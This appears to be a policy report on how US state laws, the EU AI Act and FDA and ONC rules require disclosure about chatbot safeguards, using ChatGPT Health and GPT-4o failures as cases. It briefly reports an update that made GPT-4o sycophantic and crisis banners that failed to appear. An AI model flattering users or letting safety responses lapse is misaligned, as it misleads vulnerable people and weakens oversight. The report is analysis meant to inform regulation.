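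Google backed the bills in Arizona, Hawaii and Nebraska, and its representative suggested changes to the text at a Hawaii hearing on 18 March. The Tech Oversight Project, a campaign group, alleged that technology lobbyists were giving legislators whole bills. Koustubh Bagchi of the Chamber of Progress, a trade group whose members include Google and OpenAI, replied that he had seen no model bill and that Google had simply been consistent about what it wanted. Google did not answer Transformer's questions. The bills' shared phrasing suggests a common source, but nobody has shown that Google wrote them.

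By September, all of the six states except Arizona had a chatbot law. Hawaii's final text has no exemption for chatbots inside other services, but it covers fewer kinds of chatbot than the March draft did. That draft covered "conversational artificial intelligence services", according to written testimony published by the Hawaii State Legislature (2026). The signed act, the Hawaii State Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Disclosure and Safety Act* (2026), covers only an "AI companion" that remembers past sessions, asks unprompted emotional questions and keeps up a dialogue about personal matters. A chatbot must do all three to be covered, so a general chatbot that waits for its user to raise a subject could fall outside the act. The narrower definition may therefore help companies more than the exemption would have.

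New York's S9051B would apply much more widely, to any generative chatbot that converses with users. Deployers would have to confirm that a user is not a minor before offering certain features, including flattery, unprompted emotional questions and recall of personal information from earlier sessions. A user's own statement of age would not be enough. When Eichen and Leong described the bill in July 2026, it had passed the legislature but still needed the governor's signature. Nothing in their account suggests that it would require deployers to publish test results.

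Whether a product offers companionship is a poor test of whether it gives risky advice. A symptom checker that keeps no record of past users, or a chatbot that answers questions about tenancy agreements, may not be a companion but may still cause serious harm when it is wrong.

### Telling users they face an AI

The most common duty is to tell users that they are talking to an AI. Colorado, Georgia, New York, Rhode Island and Washington require this notice even when no reasonable person would be misled. Those five states and Connecticut also require a reminder every three hours for all users. Utah's HB 452 requires a mental-health chatbot to disclose that it is an AI before first use, again when a user returns after more than seven days, and whenever the user asks.

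None of these requirements would have exposed any of the four failures between 2024 and 2026. The volunteers in Bean and colleagues' trial knew that they were using a chatbot, and OpenAI had never presented ChatGPT as anything else. Telling users that they are dealing with an AI addresses a different harm, in which they believe that the advice comes from a person, perhaps a qualified one.

Colorado, Georgia, Hawaii, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska address that harm more directly by forbidding deployers to let a chatbot claim that it provides professional mental healthcare. Colorado also bans claims that a chatbot's output is equivalent to that of a lawyer or a qualified dietitian, so its law is one of the few chatbot laws to mention legal advice. Tobey and colleagues count at least eight further state laws aimed specifically at mental-health chatbots, including Utah's.

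### Publishing a protocol

SB 243 bars a companion chatbot from engaging with users unless its deployer maintains a protocol for preventing suicide and self-harm content. The protocol must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service, and the deployer must publish "details on the protocol" on its website.

The law does not define "details", so a company could arguably comply with one true paragraph saying that its chatbot detects suicidal language and refers people to the 988 hotline. OpenAI had already said this before Ramaswamy and colleagues tested ChatGPT Health, but readers still had no way to know that its crisis banner was unreliable.

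A published protocol would have been more useful in the Raine case. Colorado, Georgia and Oregon require deployers to publish their protocols and to include escalation for users who show repeated or severe signs of crisis. Oregon also requires deployers to use clinical best practices to decide what happens when someone keeps expressing suicidal thoughts after a referral. If such a law had applied to ChatGPT in 2024, OpenAI would have had to decide what should happen after one teenager's hundredth flagged message, and to publish that decision. A school district could then have read the procedure, but it would still not have known whether the procedure worked.

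Adam's Law requires a broader document, a child safety policy, from deployers that admit children. The policy must include a "high-level description" of how the chatbot is designed to prevent "covered harms" and how it responds when it detects one. Covered harms include foreseeable physical or financial harm and severe psychological harm, so the policy must cover bad medical and financial advice as well as suicide. It must also describe the deployer's measures against 14 kinds of behaviour towards children. These include excessive flattery and, unless the chatbot is a regulated medical device, attempts to diagnose or treat a child's health.

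The flattery item requires only a high-level description of safeguards, so a deployer could comply without disclosing that nobody had tested for sycophancy, the missing fact in the case of the April 2025 sycophantic update. A deployer that bars children has to publish only how it checks ages.

Utah asks for more detail, but fewer people see it. HB 452 gives the supplier of a mental-health chatbot a legal defence if it writes a safeguard policy, files it with the state's Division of Consumer Protection and follows it. The policy must state the chatbot's purposes, abilities and limits, and explain how licensed therapists help develop it. It must also describe testing, before release and regularly afterwards, to ensure that the chatbot poses no greater risk than therapy with a licensed professional.

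That standard is demanding, and it is unusual because it compares the chatbot with a human alternative. It is voluntary and applies only to products that offer therapy or that a reasonable person would expect to provide it. It would probably not help a man who tells a general chatbot about his sleeping pills.

### Reporting numbers

Starting on 1 July 2027, California requires each deployer to report annually to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention how many crisis referrals it issued in the previous calendar year. The office must post the data. Colorado, Georgia, Oregon and Washington require deployers to publish similar counts themselves.

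The referral count is the only figure about safeguards that these state laws require deployers to report regularly, and it can't be used to calculate a failure rate. Suppose two chatbots each issue 9,000 referrals in a year. The first had 10,000 conversations in which a referral was due, and the second had 50,000. Their failure rates are 10% and 82%, but their deployers would report the same count. A rising count could mean better detection, more users in distress, or more referrals shown to people who don't need them, such as someone asking about the plot of *Hamlet*.

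Deployers reporting under SB 243 may count different things. The law requires them to report how many times they issued a "crisis service provider referral notification", but it is unclear whether that includes a hotline number in the text of a reply or only a separate banner. A company that counted both would report a higher figure than one that counted only banners, even if its users were no safer.

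An earlier version of SB 243 also required deployers to report how many times they had detected suicidal ideation, but legislators dropped that requirement before passing the bill. Reporting both numbers would have been more useful because readers could have compared detections with referrals. The figures reported in the Raine case suggest more flags than referrals, though they may not count the same events. A similar gap in an annual report would lead readers to ask what happened after the flags that didn't lead to referrals.

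Even that pair would leave out every message a classifier missed. The counts also cover only self-harm or a few related crises. If ChatGPT tells someone with a worsening asthma attack to see a doctor tomorrow, no state's annual figures will include the error.

### Submitting to outside checks

Eichen and Leong mention no audit requirement in their comparison of the twelve state laws. California has since passed Adam's Law, which requires audits of chatbots that children can use.

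From July 2027, a deployer that admits children must document its own risk assessment before it releases a new or substantially modified chatbot. The assessment must summarise the results of "any evaluation of each covered harm" and outline the methods. If the company relied only on public benchmarks, it must justify running no other tests. This rule would be a good way to catch the problem with GPT-4o's exam scores if the public had a right to see the assessment, but it does not.

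An independent auditor then examines whether the company has set up and followed the policies that the law requires. The auditor's report must describe the company's safeguards and document the tests of their effectiveness. The first audit is due by 1 January 2029, or before launch if the chatbot is released after that date, and further audits are due every two years. A company must also get an audit before releasing a substantial modification if its own assessment shows an increased risk to children.

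The company sends the Attorney General a summary within 30 business days of receiving the report, and posts a "high-level summary" on its website within 90 days. The Attorney General can obtain the report itself only for cause, and must then keep it confidential.

The statute contains two versions of the audit section, and which one applies depends on another bill. That bill, which sets up a state register of AI auditors, became law on 9 September, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), so the shorter version should take effect. Both versions have the same audit dates and publication rules.

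Companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt from audits until 2032. Trade associations had objected to the cost. A California State Assembly committee analysis of an earlier draft records the American Innovators Network's complaint that the bill would burden startups disproportionately. The exemption spares the sleep-coaching firm an expense it probably could not afford. But for five years, the law will not require audits of the filters and instructions that only exempt companies control.

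If Adam's Law had applied to ChatGPT Health, an audit under it would have had a fair chance of finding the faulty crisis banner. An auditor who asked for tests of the banner would have received either poor results or none, and either would have pointed to a problem. But the auditor has to review the company's tests, not repeat them, so a company whose tests overstated how well a safeguard worked might pass. A "high-level summary" might also leave out the failure rate.

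The sycophantic update is a harder case. The law applies to a modification that "materially changes" a chatbot's functionality or performance, but the company first decides whether a change is material, and OpenAI considered its update subtle. Even if OpenAI had carried out an assessment, it would have had no sycophancy result to summarise. A company could argue that the word "any" in "any evaluation" lets it leave a blank where it ran no test, although the separate duty to describe its methods suggests otherwise.

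Adam's Law addresses two of the other gaps, though not through disclosure. By default, it limits children to one hour per session and two hours a day. For older teenagers, it requires controls to keep safeguards from weakening if a chatbot remembers past conversations. A parent might prefer a time limit to a table of failure rates by number of messages, but outsiders still won't learn whether safeguards hold for the full hour.

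The law also requires deployers to test the interface with representative children and parents by 1 January 2028, and every two years after that, to check that they can find and use the safety features. The tests do not have to cover whether anyone acts sensibly on the chatbot's advice, which is where the users in Bean and colleagues' trial went wrong.

Legislators removed several provisions that would have given outsiders more information. An earlier version of SB 243 would have required independent audits with public summaries. An earlier version of Adam's Law would have sent every audit report to the Attorney General, who would have published an annual report on them starting in 2028.

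### The EU AI Act and its narrower "deployer"

The EU's AI Act places most of its duties on the "provider", the organisation that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and markets it under its own name. A "deployer" is an organisation or person that uses an AI system under its own authority, other than for personal purposes. The sleep-coaching firm sells an app under its own brand, so it is a provider under EU law, as OpenAI is for ChatGPT. A clinic that licenses the app for its patients would be a deployer. A European rule addressed to "deployers" would therefore not cover most of the companies that offer advice-giving AI to the public.

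Since 2 August 2026, providers have had to ensure that people know they are interacting with an AI, unless it is obvious. Since 2 August 2025, developers of general-purpose models have also had to give the companies that build on them enough information to understand the model's capabilities and limits. This partly solves the sleep-coaching firm's problem. The American state laws hold the firm responsible for its chatbot but give it no comparable right to information from OpenAI.

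The Act requires the most disclosure from providers of "high-risk" systems. They must give deployers instructions for use that include the system's accuracy, the metrics used to measure it, and any foreseeable circumstances in which the system may endanger health or safety. Where appropriate, the instructions must also include how well the system works for particular groups of people. A hospital could use these instructions to look for weaknesses in how a triage chatbot handles emergencies before buying it. The US government has repealed its nearest equivalent, a model-card rule for health software.

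These duties were due to begin in August 2026, but the EU postponed them. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026), they will now begin on 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as triage of emergency patients. For AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate, such as many medical devices, they will begin on 2 August 2028.

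Most general chatbots will probably fall outside both groups, because the classification depends largely on the purpose the provider states. A chatbot does not become a triage system merely because people describe chest pain to it. The accuracy figures go to the organisation using the system, and patients have no general right to see them.

The Act gives individuals a right, in some cases, to an explanation of a decision that an organisation makes about them. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a bank's automated system refusing someone a loan. The right does not cover someone who asks a chatbot whether to take out a loan and then follows its advice, because that person alone made the decision.

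### Laws on frontier models

A separate group of laws covers frontier models, the most powerful general-purpose ones. These laws bind developers, so they apply to OpenAI because it trains models, not because it offers ChatGPT. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit's presentation *Everything You Need to Know About U.S. AI Legislation and Regulation* summarises the two main ones, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. Both apply to developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations and have revenues above $500 million, though some of SB 53's duties also bind smaller frontier developers. Illinois has a similar law.

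SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, and the RAISE Act takes effect a year later. Under SB 53, large developers must publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risk. This framework belongs with the protocols. They must also publish a transparency report with each new or substantially modified frontier model, including a summary of their risk assessments and of how much outside evaluators were involved. Finally, they must report critical safety incidents to the state.

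SB 53 defines catastrophe narrowly, as a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, through such means as a biological weapon or a model escaping its developer's control. The death of one teenager falls far below that threshold. A chatbot that underestimates the severity of asthma attacks would not meet it either, even if it eventually harmed more than 50 patients, because each case would be a separate incident. A developer could therefore comply fully with a system card that covers biological threats at length and never mentions emergency triage.

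SB 53 nevertheless has two requirements that the chatbot laws lack. Developers must publish disclosures each time they substantially change a model, and they must publish a summary of what their risk assessments found. The annual report under SB 243 contains a protocol and a count of referrals, but it need not include any test results.

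## Describing the product and its safeguards

A disclosure rule has to start with a description of the product, because a failure rate is of little use to someone who doesn't know which model produced it, what instructions the model had, or which safeguards were running. AI companies publish such descriptions in model cards and system cards, mostly by choice. In January 2025 the US government began requiring something similar for predictive tools in hospital software, but it has since repealed the requirement, partly because it saw no evidence that anyone was reading the descriptions.

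### What the cards contain

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell et al., 2019) proposed a one- to two-page record in nine parts. The record identifies the model and its version, states its intended uses, and lists the groups of people and the conditions that might affect its performance. It then explains the performance measures, test data and training data, gives the results, and ends with ethical considerations and caveats. One example card, for a model that detects smiles in photographs, gave separate error rates for older and younger men and women, because a good average can hide a high error rate for one group. ChatGPT Health's overall triage accuracy hid its trouble with asthma in the same way.

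A developer can list most of the conditions that matter for a smile detector, which does one thing, but not for a chatbot, because the same model may coach one person on sleep and explain a tenancy agreement to another. System cards report many separate tests but still omit much of the product.

The main results in OpenAI's system card for GPT-4o left out sycophancy and did not separate long conversations from short ones, gaps that the sycophantic update and the Raine case exposed. The card also describes the model at one date, but the product kept changing. Between writing the card and May 2026, OpenAI added routing to reasoning models, age prediction, safety summaries and Trusted Contact to ChatGPT, and announced them in separate posts. Anyone who wanted to know what would happen to the man with the sleeping pills had to find the posts, check which were still accurate, and guess how the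 safeguards interacted. Cards for newer models probably contain more about crises, since OpenAI has widened its standard tests. But if a company adds or removes a safeguard between launches, the change won't appear in a card unless the company chooses to write a supplement.

### How much companies disclose

Early model cards were often incomplete. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang et al., 2024) analysed 32,111 cards on Hugging Face, a site where people share models. Developers filled in the section on training most often, and the sections on environmental impact, limitations and evaluation least often. The last two are where a reader is most likely to find a warning of a failure. Many of the cards came from individuals and small teams, so the study is poor evidence about what large companies do now.

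The best measure for the large companies is an annual index. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) scored 13 companies out of 100. They listed indicators, each with notes on what a company must publish to satisfy it and an example of a good answer. They asked the companies for reports on their flagship models and gathered the information themselves for six, including Anthropic. They then scored each company and discussed the results with those willing to talk.

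The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to just under 41 in 2025, not far above the 37 of the first edition in 2023. OpenAI lost 14 points, Meta 29 and Mistral 37. Some of the drop may be due to changes in the index itself. The researchers rewrote the indicators for 2025, added questions on data acquisition, usage and monitoring, and scored several companies for the first time, including xAI, which got 14. But some companies did stop publishing information they had disclosed before. In 2024, for example, AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power and energy used in training, but in 2025 it did not.

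Most companies test their flagship models extensively, but many explain too little about their methods for outsiders to repeat the tests, and only some let outside evaluators examine a model before release. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its test questions. A model trained on questions from MedQA, a medical exam benchmark, can score well on it without being much good at medicine, so a MedQA score is hard to interpret without knowing the overlap. Companies also disclosed very little about how people use their models after release or what effects that use has.

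Companies that sell mainly to other businesses were considerably more open than the rest. IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs took the top three places in the index, and IBM scored 95. Their customers may demand the information, as a hospital would when deciding whether to license a chatbot, but this can't be confirmed from the index. IBM and AI21 Labs also release open models, so openness may just be part of how they do business.

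Asking specific questions also seems to help. In 2024, when the researchers first required companies to submit their own reports, the companies disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators. This accounted for much of the rise in the average score from 37 to 58. But the companies didn't have to keep answering, and the average score fell the next year.

Unlike the transparency index, which is about models, *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) covers 30 widely used agents, which are AI products that can carry out a task in several steps using tools such as a web browser. Twelve were chat applications, including ChatGPT Agent. The researchers looked for 45 pieces of public information about each agent and ran no tests of their own. They found nothing for 227 of the 1,350 entries (about one in six) and for 135 of the 240 safety entries (more than half).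 The companies behind 25 of the 30 agents disclosed no internal safety results, and only four agents had safety evaluations specific to the agent.

The researchers counted only information about the agent, not documents about the underlying model. This makes the results look harsh, since nearly all the agents run on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, whose model cards the companies could have cited. But those cards would not describe an agent's own instructions, tools or filters. Many of the 30 agents automate office work, so the figures don't apply directly to health chatbots. They do suggest that a poorly documented product can be built on a well-documented model.

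### The model-card rule for hospital software

For almost two years, US regulations have required something close to a model card for one class of AI product. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the health department, runs the programme that certifies electronic health record software. Certification is voluntary, but hospitals need certified software to take part in some Medicare programmes, and 96% of hospitals had it in 2021.

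From January 2025, ONC's Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability rule (HTI-1) required developers of certified health record software to give users 31 facts, called "source attributes", about each predictive tool they supplied. A typical tool alerts users that a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) describes this as the first federal transparency requirement for predictive AI in certified health records.

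The attributes covered much of what Mitchell and colleagues had proposed. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024), from a health technology association, lists the tool's developer and funder, its output, its intended and out-of-scope uses, and descriptions of its training and test data. Users had to have access to a plain-language description on the screen or through a link. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a blog post about the repeal, adds known risks, validation, performance, and plans for maintenance and monitoring. Developers also had to manage their tools' risks.

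ONC proposed the repeal in December 2025 and released the final rule, HTI-5, on 26 October 2026, to take effect on 28 December. Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, reports that the rule removes 14 certification criteria and revises seven others. The $1.55 billion is the expected saving from the whole package, not the cost of the model cards.

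In its proposed rule (Federal Register, 2025), ONC argued mainly that people were not using the attributes. Software developers had reported that most clinicians lacked the time or technical background to engage with them during care. ONC added that it had "no publicly available evidence indicating that a single doctor, nurse, or administrator" had opened one. It had also seen no public evidence that the existing rule had improved care, for instance by leading a hospital to drop a poor algorithm or test one on its own data. It concluded that it had been wrong to assume hospitals would find the information valuable when choosing tools.

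The predicted savings had not appeared either. In HTI-1, ONC had estimated that better-informed hospitals would use more accurate sepsis models and save up to $3 billion over ten years. Developers complained about the cost of compliance and said the rule was unfair because technology companies outside the certification programme could sell similar AI without the same duties. Politics also played a part. HTI-1 had cited two executive orders that President Trump revoked in January 2025, and a new order required agencies to review actions taken under one of them.

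ONC had little evidence on readership. For the developers' reports, it cited an April 2025 letter from the EHR Association, whose members make the software and bore the cost of the rule. Users had then had access to the attributes for less than four months. ONC cited no usage logs or hospital surveys. A lack of public evidence that people read something is weak evidence that they don't, especially if nobody is required to count readers. It was also too early to judge a ten-year estimate, because the proposal came out within a year of the first cards.

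According to Nonalgorithmic, a large majority of public comments opposed removing the cards. Some commenters replied that ONC was considering the wrong readers, because a hospital's governance, procurement and safety teams had good reason to study a model card even if a doctor on a night shift was never likely to. The California Attorney General (2026) compared the cards to a nutrition label and argued that they can show whether a system might produce biased or incorrect conclusions.

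The most relevant comment came from the buyers. The American Hospital Association's *AHA Comments on ASTP/ONC Health Care Technology Interoperability Proposed Rule* (2026) asked ONC to keep the requirement. Hospitals had told the association that it was one of the few transparency standards that helped them buy and introduce AI tools. This evidence was also second-hand, and the letter did not name a hospital that had rejected a tool, or used one differently, because of a card.

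Guidance from ONC (2024) weakens the argument about clinicians. ONC had explained that a developer's customers could limit access to source attributes to selected users. If a hospital did not include its doctors and nurses, they would never open a card, but the rule could still be working well.

According to Nonalgorithmic's summary of the final rule, ONC acknowledged the value of transparency but removed the requirement. It reasoned that clinicians rarely opened the cards during care, that compliance discouraged investment, and that algorithm safety was a matter for the FDA and the federal rule against discrimination in healthcare. Many of these tools fall outside the FDA's review of medical devices, which leaves only the discrimination rule for them. The EHR Association (2026) said it was pleased that ONC had adopted several of its recommendations.

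Hospitals can still demand the same facts in their contracts, as the blog post advises, but members of the public can't negotiate a contract with OpenAI. Repealing a similar rule for general chatbots would therefore leave the public with fewer ways than hospitals have to get those facts.

A drafter can avoid some of ONC's difficulties by stating in the rule who should read the description and by collecting evidence of its use from the first day. Deployers could count how often people open it. Hospitals and school districts could report, in a line or two, any purchase they changed or cancelled because of it. The first review should come late enough for buyers to have made such decisions. The developers' complaint about fairness is harder to answer because it depends on which companies the rule covers. A rule that covered companion chatbots but not a symptom checker giving similar advice would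 invite the same objection.

### Whether cards help people foresee failures

No published experiment seems to have tested whether people given a product's model card or system card predict or avoid its failures better than people who aren't given one. This is a serious gap in the case for requiring these cards, given how long companies have been writing them.

In an experiment, Liang and colleagues wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had sparse cards or none, and found a moderate association between the new cards and a rise in weekly downloads. The rise doesn't show whether people understood the models better or trusted them more because their pages looked professional. If it was trust, a card could help a bad model spread faster.

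Better evidence comes from a study of much shorter descriptions. Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior*, asked 225 people to detect fake reviews, classify satellite images or identify birds with the help of an AI. Some saw descriptions of how the AI performed on particular kinds of cases. These descriptions could make people and AI more accurate together, partly by helping people notice when the AI was wrong. The equivalent for ChatGPT Health would be a sentence telling users that it often understates the urgency of asthma attacks. People in the study saw the descriptions while doing the task, whereas someone with a wheezing child is unlikely to have a system card open. The study supports telling people about specific weaknesses, but it does little to show whether a company should publish a 100-page document.

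A regulator could fill the gap with the forecasting comparison described earlier, in which one group reads the disclosure and the other reads only the company's marketing. Before requiring the format, it could test a draft description this way and drop any field that did not improve readers' forecasts and had no other use.

### Fields for a deployer's description

Because there is little evidence that long documents help, a deployer's description should be short, and each entry should give the reader something to act on. The description should cover the model and its version, its current instructions, each safeguard and what triggers it, untested uses, and the date and content of each change. The following invented example shows how the six-person firm might describe its sleep-coaching chatbot.

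| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model and version | An OpenAI model, version of 3 September 2026. The chatbot stays on this version until the firm changes it. |
| Instructions in force | Discuss only sleep. Never suggest a dose of a prescription medicine. If a user mentions suicide, give the 988 number, even though the subject is not sleep. OpenAI may add instructions that the firm cannot see. |
| Uses not tested | Conversations of more than 20 messages; languages other than English; pregnancy; breathing problems during sleep; users who take several medicines |
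| Changes | 20 September 2026: moved from the model's June version to its September version. Repeated the crisis tests but not the medicine tests. |
| | 12 October 2026: added the instruction about suicide, after the chatbot told a tester that it could only discuss sleep. |

The safeguards need a table of their own, because a reader has to see what sets each one off and what it leaves out.

| Safeguard | Trigger | What happens | Who controls it | What it leaves out |
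|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crisis referral | The user expresses suicidal thoughts | The reply gives the 988 number | OpenAI, through training; the firm, through its instruction | Medical emergencies |
| Medicine filter | A reply contains a dose of a prescription sleeping pill | The software replaces the reply with advice to ask a pharmacist | The firm | Herbal and over-the-counter remedies |
| Age check | A new user gives a date of birth that makes them under 18 | The user cannot open an account | The firm | Children who give a false date |
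| Human review | None | Nobody at the firm sees the conversation, even in a crisis | Nobody | Everything |

**Model and version.** This entry lets a reader look up research on the same model. A clinic that knew a chatbot ran on GPT-4o could find Bean and colleagues' trial and ask the deployer whether it had tested its own product with real users. A phrase like "powered by advanced AI" gives the clinic nothing to search for. The model name needs a date, because OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness without renaming it. A large deployer may also run two versions at once, as OpenAI did when it tried its April 2025 update on a small number of users. It could show the version in each user's settings so that anyone reporting a harmful answer can say which version gave it.

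**Instructions.** Many deployers will object to publishing their instructions in full, and may have good reasons, such as protecting trade secrets. A summary would be enough for most readers if it had to include every instruction that limits what the chatbot will discuss, affects what it does when someone is in danger, or overrides one of the developer's defaults. The deployer should not be free to include only the instructions it regards as safety measures. To save money, the firm told its chatbot to discuss only sleep, but a suicide-prevention charity would want to know about that instruction more than any other.

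The firm must also be free to write "not known". If it has to complete every entry, it will make confident guesses about the ones that depend on OpenAI, which is worse than leaving them blank. The rule could instead require the developer to supply the entries on training and any filters it runs, for the deployer to copy. The EU's AI Act already imposes a similar duty, but in the United States the rule would have to create one.

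**Triggers.** Stating what triggers a safeguard lets outsiders check whether it works as described. If OpenAI had stated that the crisis banner in ChatGPT Health appears whenever a user describes suicidal thoughts, Ramaswamy and colleagues' test would have shown that the statement was false. If OpenAI had stated a narrower trigger, readers would have known about the gap in coverage before anyone ran a test. A plain sentence is enough to describe the trigger. It doesn't have to include a filter's exact threshold or word list, which might help people evade the filter.

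The entry for what happens after a flag would have had to cover repeated flags like those in the Raine case. A company that had to publish "nothing further" might well find that uncomfortable enough to act.

**Uses not tested.** A test should count only if the tester ran it on the product that users get, with the deployer's instructions and filters in place. The firm should not mark medical emergencies as tested just because OpenAI scores its models on emergency referral. OpenAI did not test the model with an instruction to discuss only sleep, and that instruction might stop the chatbot from telling a user with chest pain to call an ambulance. Staufer and colleagues applied a similar standard when they ignored evaluations of the underlying model. The entry shows only whether a test exists, so the deployer needs to report the results, and how it got them, separately.

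**Changes.** The log should include every change to the model, the instructions or the safeguards, and note which tests the deployer repeated. A small firm would add a few lines a month, most of them available from its software's records. A company the size of OpenAI might add dozens of lines a week, but nobody needs to read them all, since people will consult the log when something has gone wrong. If a crisis banner stops appearing in the second week of March, a researcher can check what the company changed the week before.

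## Reporting how well safeguards work, as device summaries do

A reader can learn from a good description of a chatbot that it has a crisis banner and what should trigger it, but not how often the banner appears when someone needs it. Device summaries are the closest existing model for reporting that rate. A drafter should know which kind to copy, because the FDA itself writes the summaries for high-risk devices, while manufacturers write the shorter 510(k) summaries.

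### The summary for high-risk devices

A company that wants to sell a high-risk medical device in the United States must apply for premarket approval. FDA reviewers examine its laboratory, animal and human studies, and the agency can reject the device. If the FDA approves it, the agency must publish a Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data with the approval order. Reviewers work from the *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness (SSED) Template*, which calls for a balanced account of the evidence behind the decision, "both positive and negative". The company may submit a draft, but the reviewer must put it into the standard format and remove any claim that the clinical results do not support.

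Much of the summary covers the main clinical study. The reviewer states who could take part, how long the study followed them, and what counted as success for each patient and for the study as a whole. The reviewer also has to account for everyone who enrolled, so a reader can see how many patients dropped out before the last check-up. One table compares the participants' sex, age and race with those of Americans who have the disease. Another lists the adverse effects, with numbers and rates. For a diagnostic device, the reviewer considers the risk of false positives and false negatives. If nobody analysed the results for some group, such as older patients, the reviewer must add a sentence saying so.

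Some entries in a device summary would be unusual in a system card. The reviewer lists the alternative treatments, notes whether the company has withdrawn the device from any market over safety or effectiveness, and reports how many of the study's investigators had a financial interest in the device. If an outside panel advised the FDA, the summary includes the panel's votes and the FDA's reasons for departing from its advice, if it did. A similar entry for the April 2025 update to GPT-4o would have recorded the expert testers' unease and OpenAI's reasons for overruling them.

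A company could put nearly all of this in a system card. But no outside reviewer with the power to keep the product off the market would have examined the evidence. If FDA staff suspect that an investigator's financial interest has affected the results, they can audit the data, ask for further studies or leave out a study site. They also decide whether the benefits probably outweigh the risks for a stated use.

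*Transparency of artificial intelligence/machine learning-enabled medical devices* (Shick, Webber and colleagues, 2024) reports that healthcare providers at a 2021 FDA workshop said they wanted to trust AI devices at face value, without an in-depth review of whether a device would work for their own patients. A table of failure rates from OpenAI would not let them skip that review. Unless a regulator reviews the figures, a disclosure rule depends on readers who will check them, such as researchers and larger institutional buyers.

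### The shorter summary for similar devices

Most AI devices reach the market by an easier route, in which the manufacturer shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, called the predicate. The federal regulation *Content and format of a 510(k) summary* (eCFR) requires the manufacturer to name the predicate, compare the two devices' technology, and describe the new device in terms "such as might be found in the labeling or promotional material". If the FDA's decision also rested on performance data, the manufacturer must add "a brief discussion" of the tests, which should describe the people tested and any adverse effects, where applicable. The regulation does not require a count of patients who dropped out, results by subgroup, or the investigators' financial interests.

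*Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin, Jain and colleagues, 2025) points out that small added risks can accumulate over several generations of devices when each is compared only with its predecessor, which may itself have reached the market without rigorous clinical testing. AI companies make a similar comparison when they report how much better a new model is than the last one but not how often either fails.

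### When a chatbot counts as a device

Under US law, software is a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat, cure, mitigate or prevent a disease. The FDA judges that intention largely by what the maker claims. Congress has excluded software that only encourages a healthy lifestyle, and some software that helps health professionals make decisions. The second exclusion does not cover software that advises patients directly. The FDA revised its guidance on both exclusions in January 2026. According to Mondaq's account of an FDA advisory meeting in November 2025, the agency also chooses not to enforce its requirements for some low-risk software, and experts at the meeting asked for a clearer line between devices and wellness products.

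The hypothetical sleep-coaching firm would probably stay outside the FDA's rules if it promised to help people build better sleep habits. If it promised to treat insomnia, its app would probably be a device, even if it gave the same advice. A general chatbot will usually stay outside the rules too if its maker disclaims diagnosis and treatment.

No generative AI product has yet gone through the process. MedTech Dive reported in autumn 2026 that no medical device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way. Moen (2026) counted 1,614 AI devices on the FDA's list in September, and none was a generative AI product for a mental-health condition. A mental-health app company publishes Moen's tracker, *Is AI Therapy FDA Approved?*

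In August, the FDA (2026) asked for comments on how it should regulate such devices. According to the law firm Katten, its discussion paper proposes stricter expectations for products that are more autonomous or whose advice matters more clinically. The paper also describes a "competency assessment", loosely modelled on the training of doctors, in which a product would first undergo benchmark tests and then need its results confirmed in clinical use. The second stage might have revealed the gap that Bean and colleagues found between models' scores and their users' decisions. The paper is not policy, and *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reported that the agency had received hundreds of comments. For now, a drafter can borrow the format of a device summary but can't rely on the FDA to review the contents.

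### What researchers found in the summaries

The FDA's longer summaries have let outsiders see what companies left out of medical journals. *Selective reporting in trials of high risk cardiovascular devices* (Chang, Dhruva and colleagues, 2015) compared the summaries for heart devices approved between 2000 and 2010 with journal articles. The summaries covered 177 studies of 106 devices, and only 86 of those studies had appeared in a journal, MDedge reported. For the published studies, the main results matched those in the FDA's summary only 45% of the time, according to The BMJ's *The many problems of the research enterprise* (2015). A later analysis found that 80% of studies behind devices approved from 2011 to 2013 had appeared in journals, Cardiovascular Business reported. Researchers could measure both publication rates only because the FDA had published an account of each study it relied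 on.

The summaries for AI devices are much less informative. Lin and colleagues examined 691 devices that the FDA had cleared by July 2023. The summaries for 660 of these devices (95.5%) gave no demographic information about the people studied. Summaries omitted the study design for 46.7% of devices and the sample size for 53.3%. Only 24% of summaries reported sensitivity, the share of true cases a device detects. Six summaries reported a randomised trial, and three reported what happened to patients.

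*Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker, Baj and colleagues, 2025) looked for evidence that devices would work on patients unlike those in the original tests. Its sample of 903 devices, listed by August 2024, must overlap heavily with the other sample. The public documents for 505 devices (55.9%) included a clinical study. Of those 505, only 28.7% had results by sex and 23.2% by age. Other researchers scored 1,012 summaries on 17 characteristics of how the manufacturer had developed and tested the AI. The average score was 3.3, and summaries written after the FDA published its good-practice principles in 2021 scored only 0.88 points higher.

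The problem is partly a lack of evidence to summarise. By December 2025 the FDA had authorised 1,357 AI devices. According to 2 Minute Medicine, researchers could link only 34 of them to registered prospective trials, which enrol patients and then follow them, and three to tests of outcomes such as deaths or hospital readmissions.

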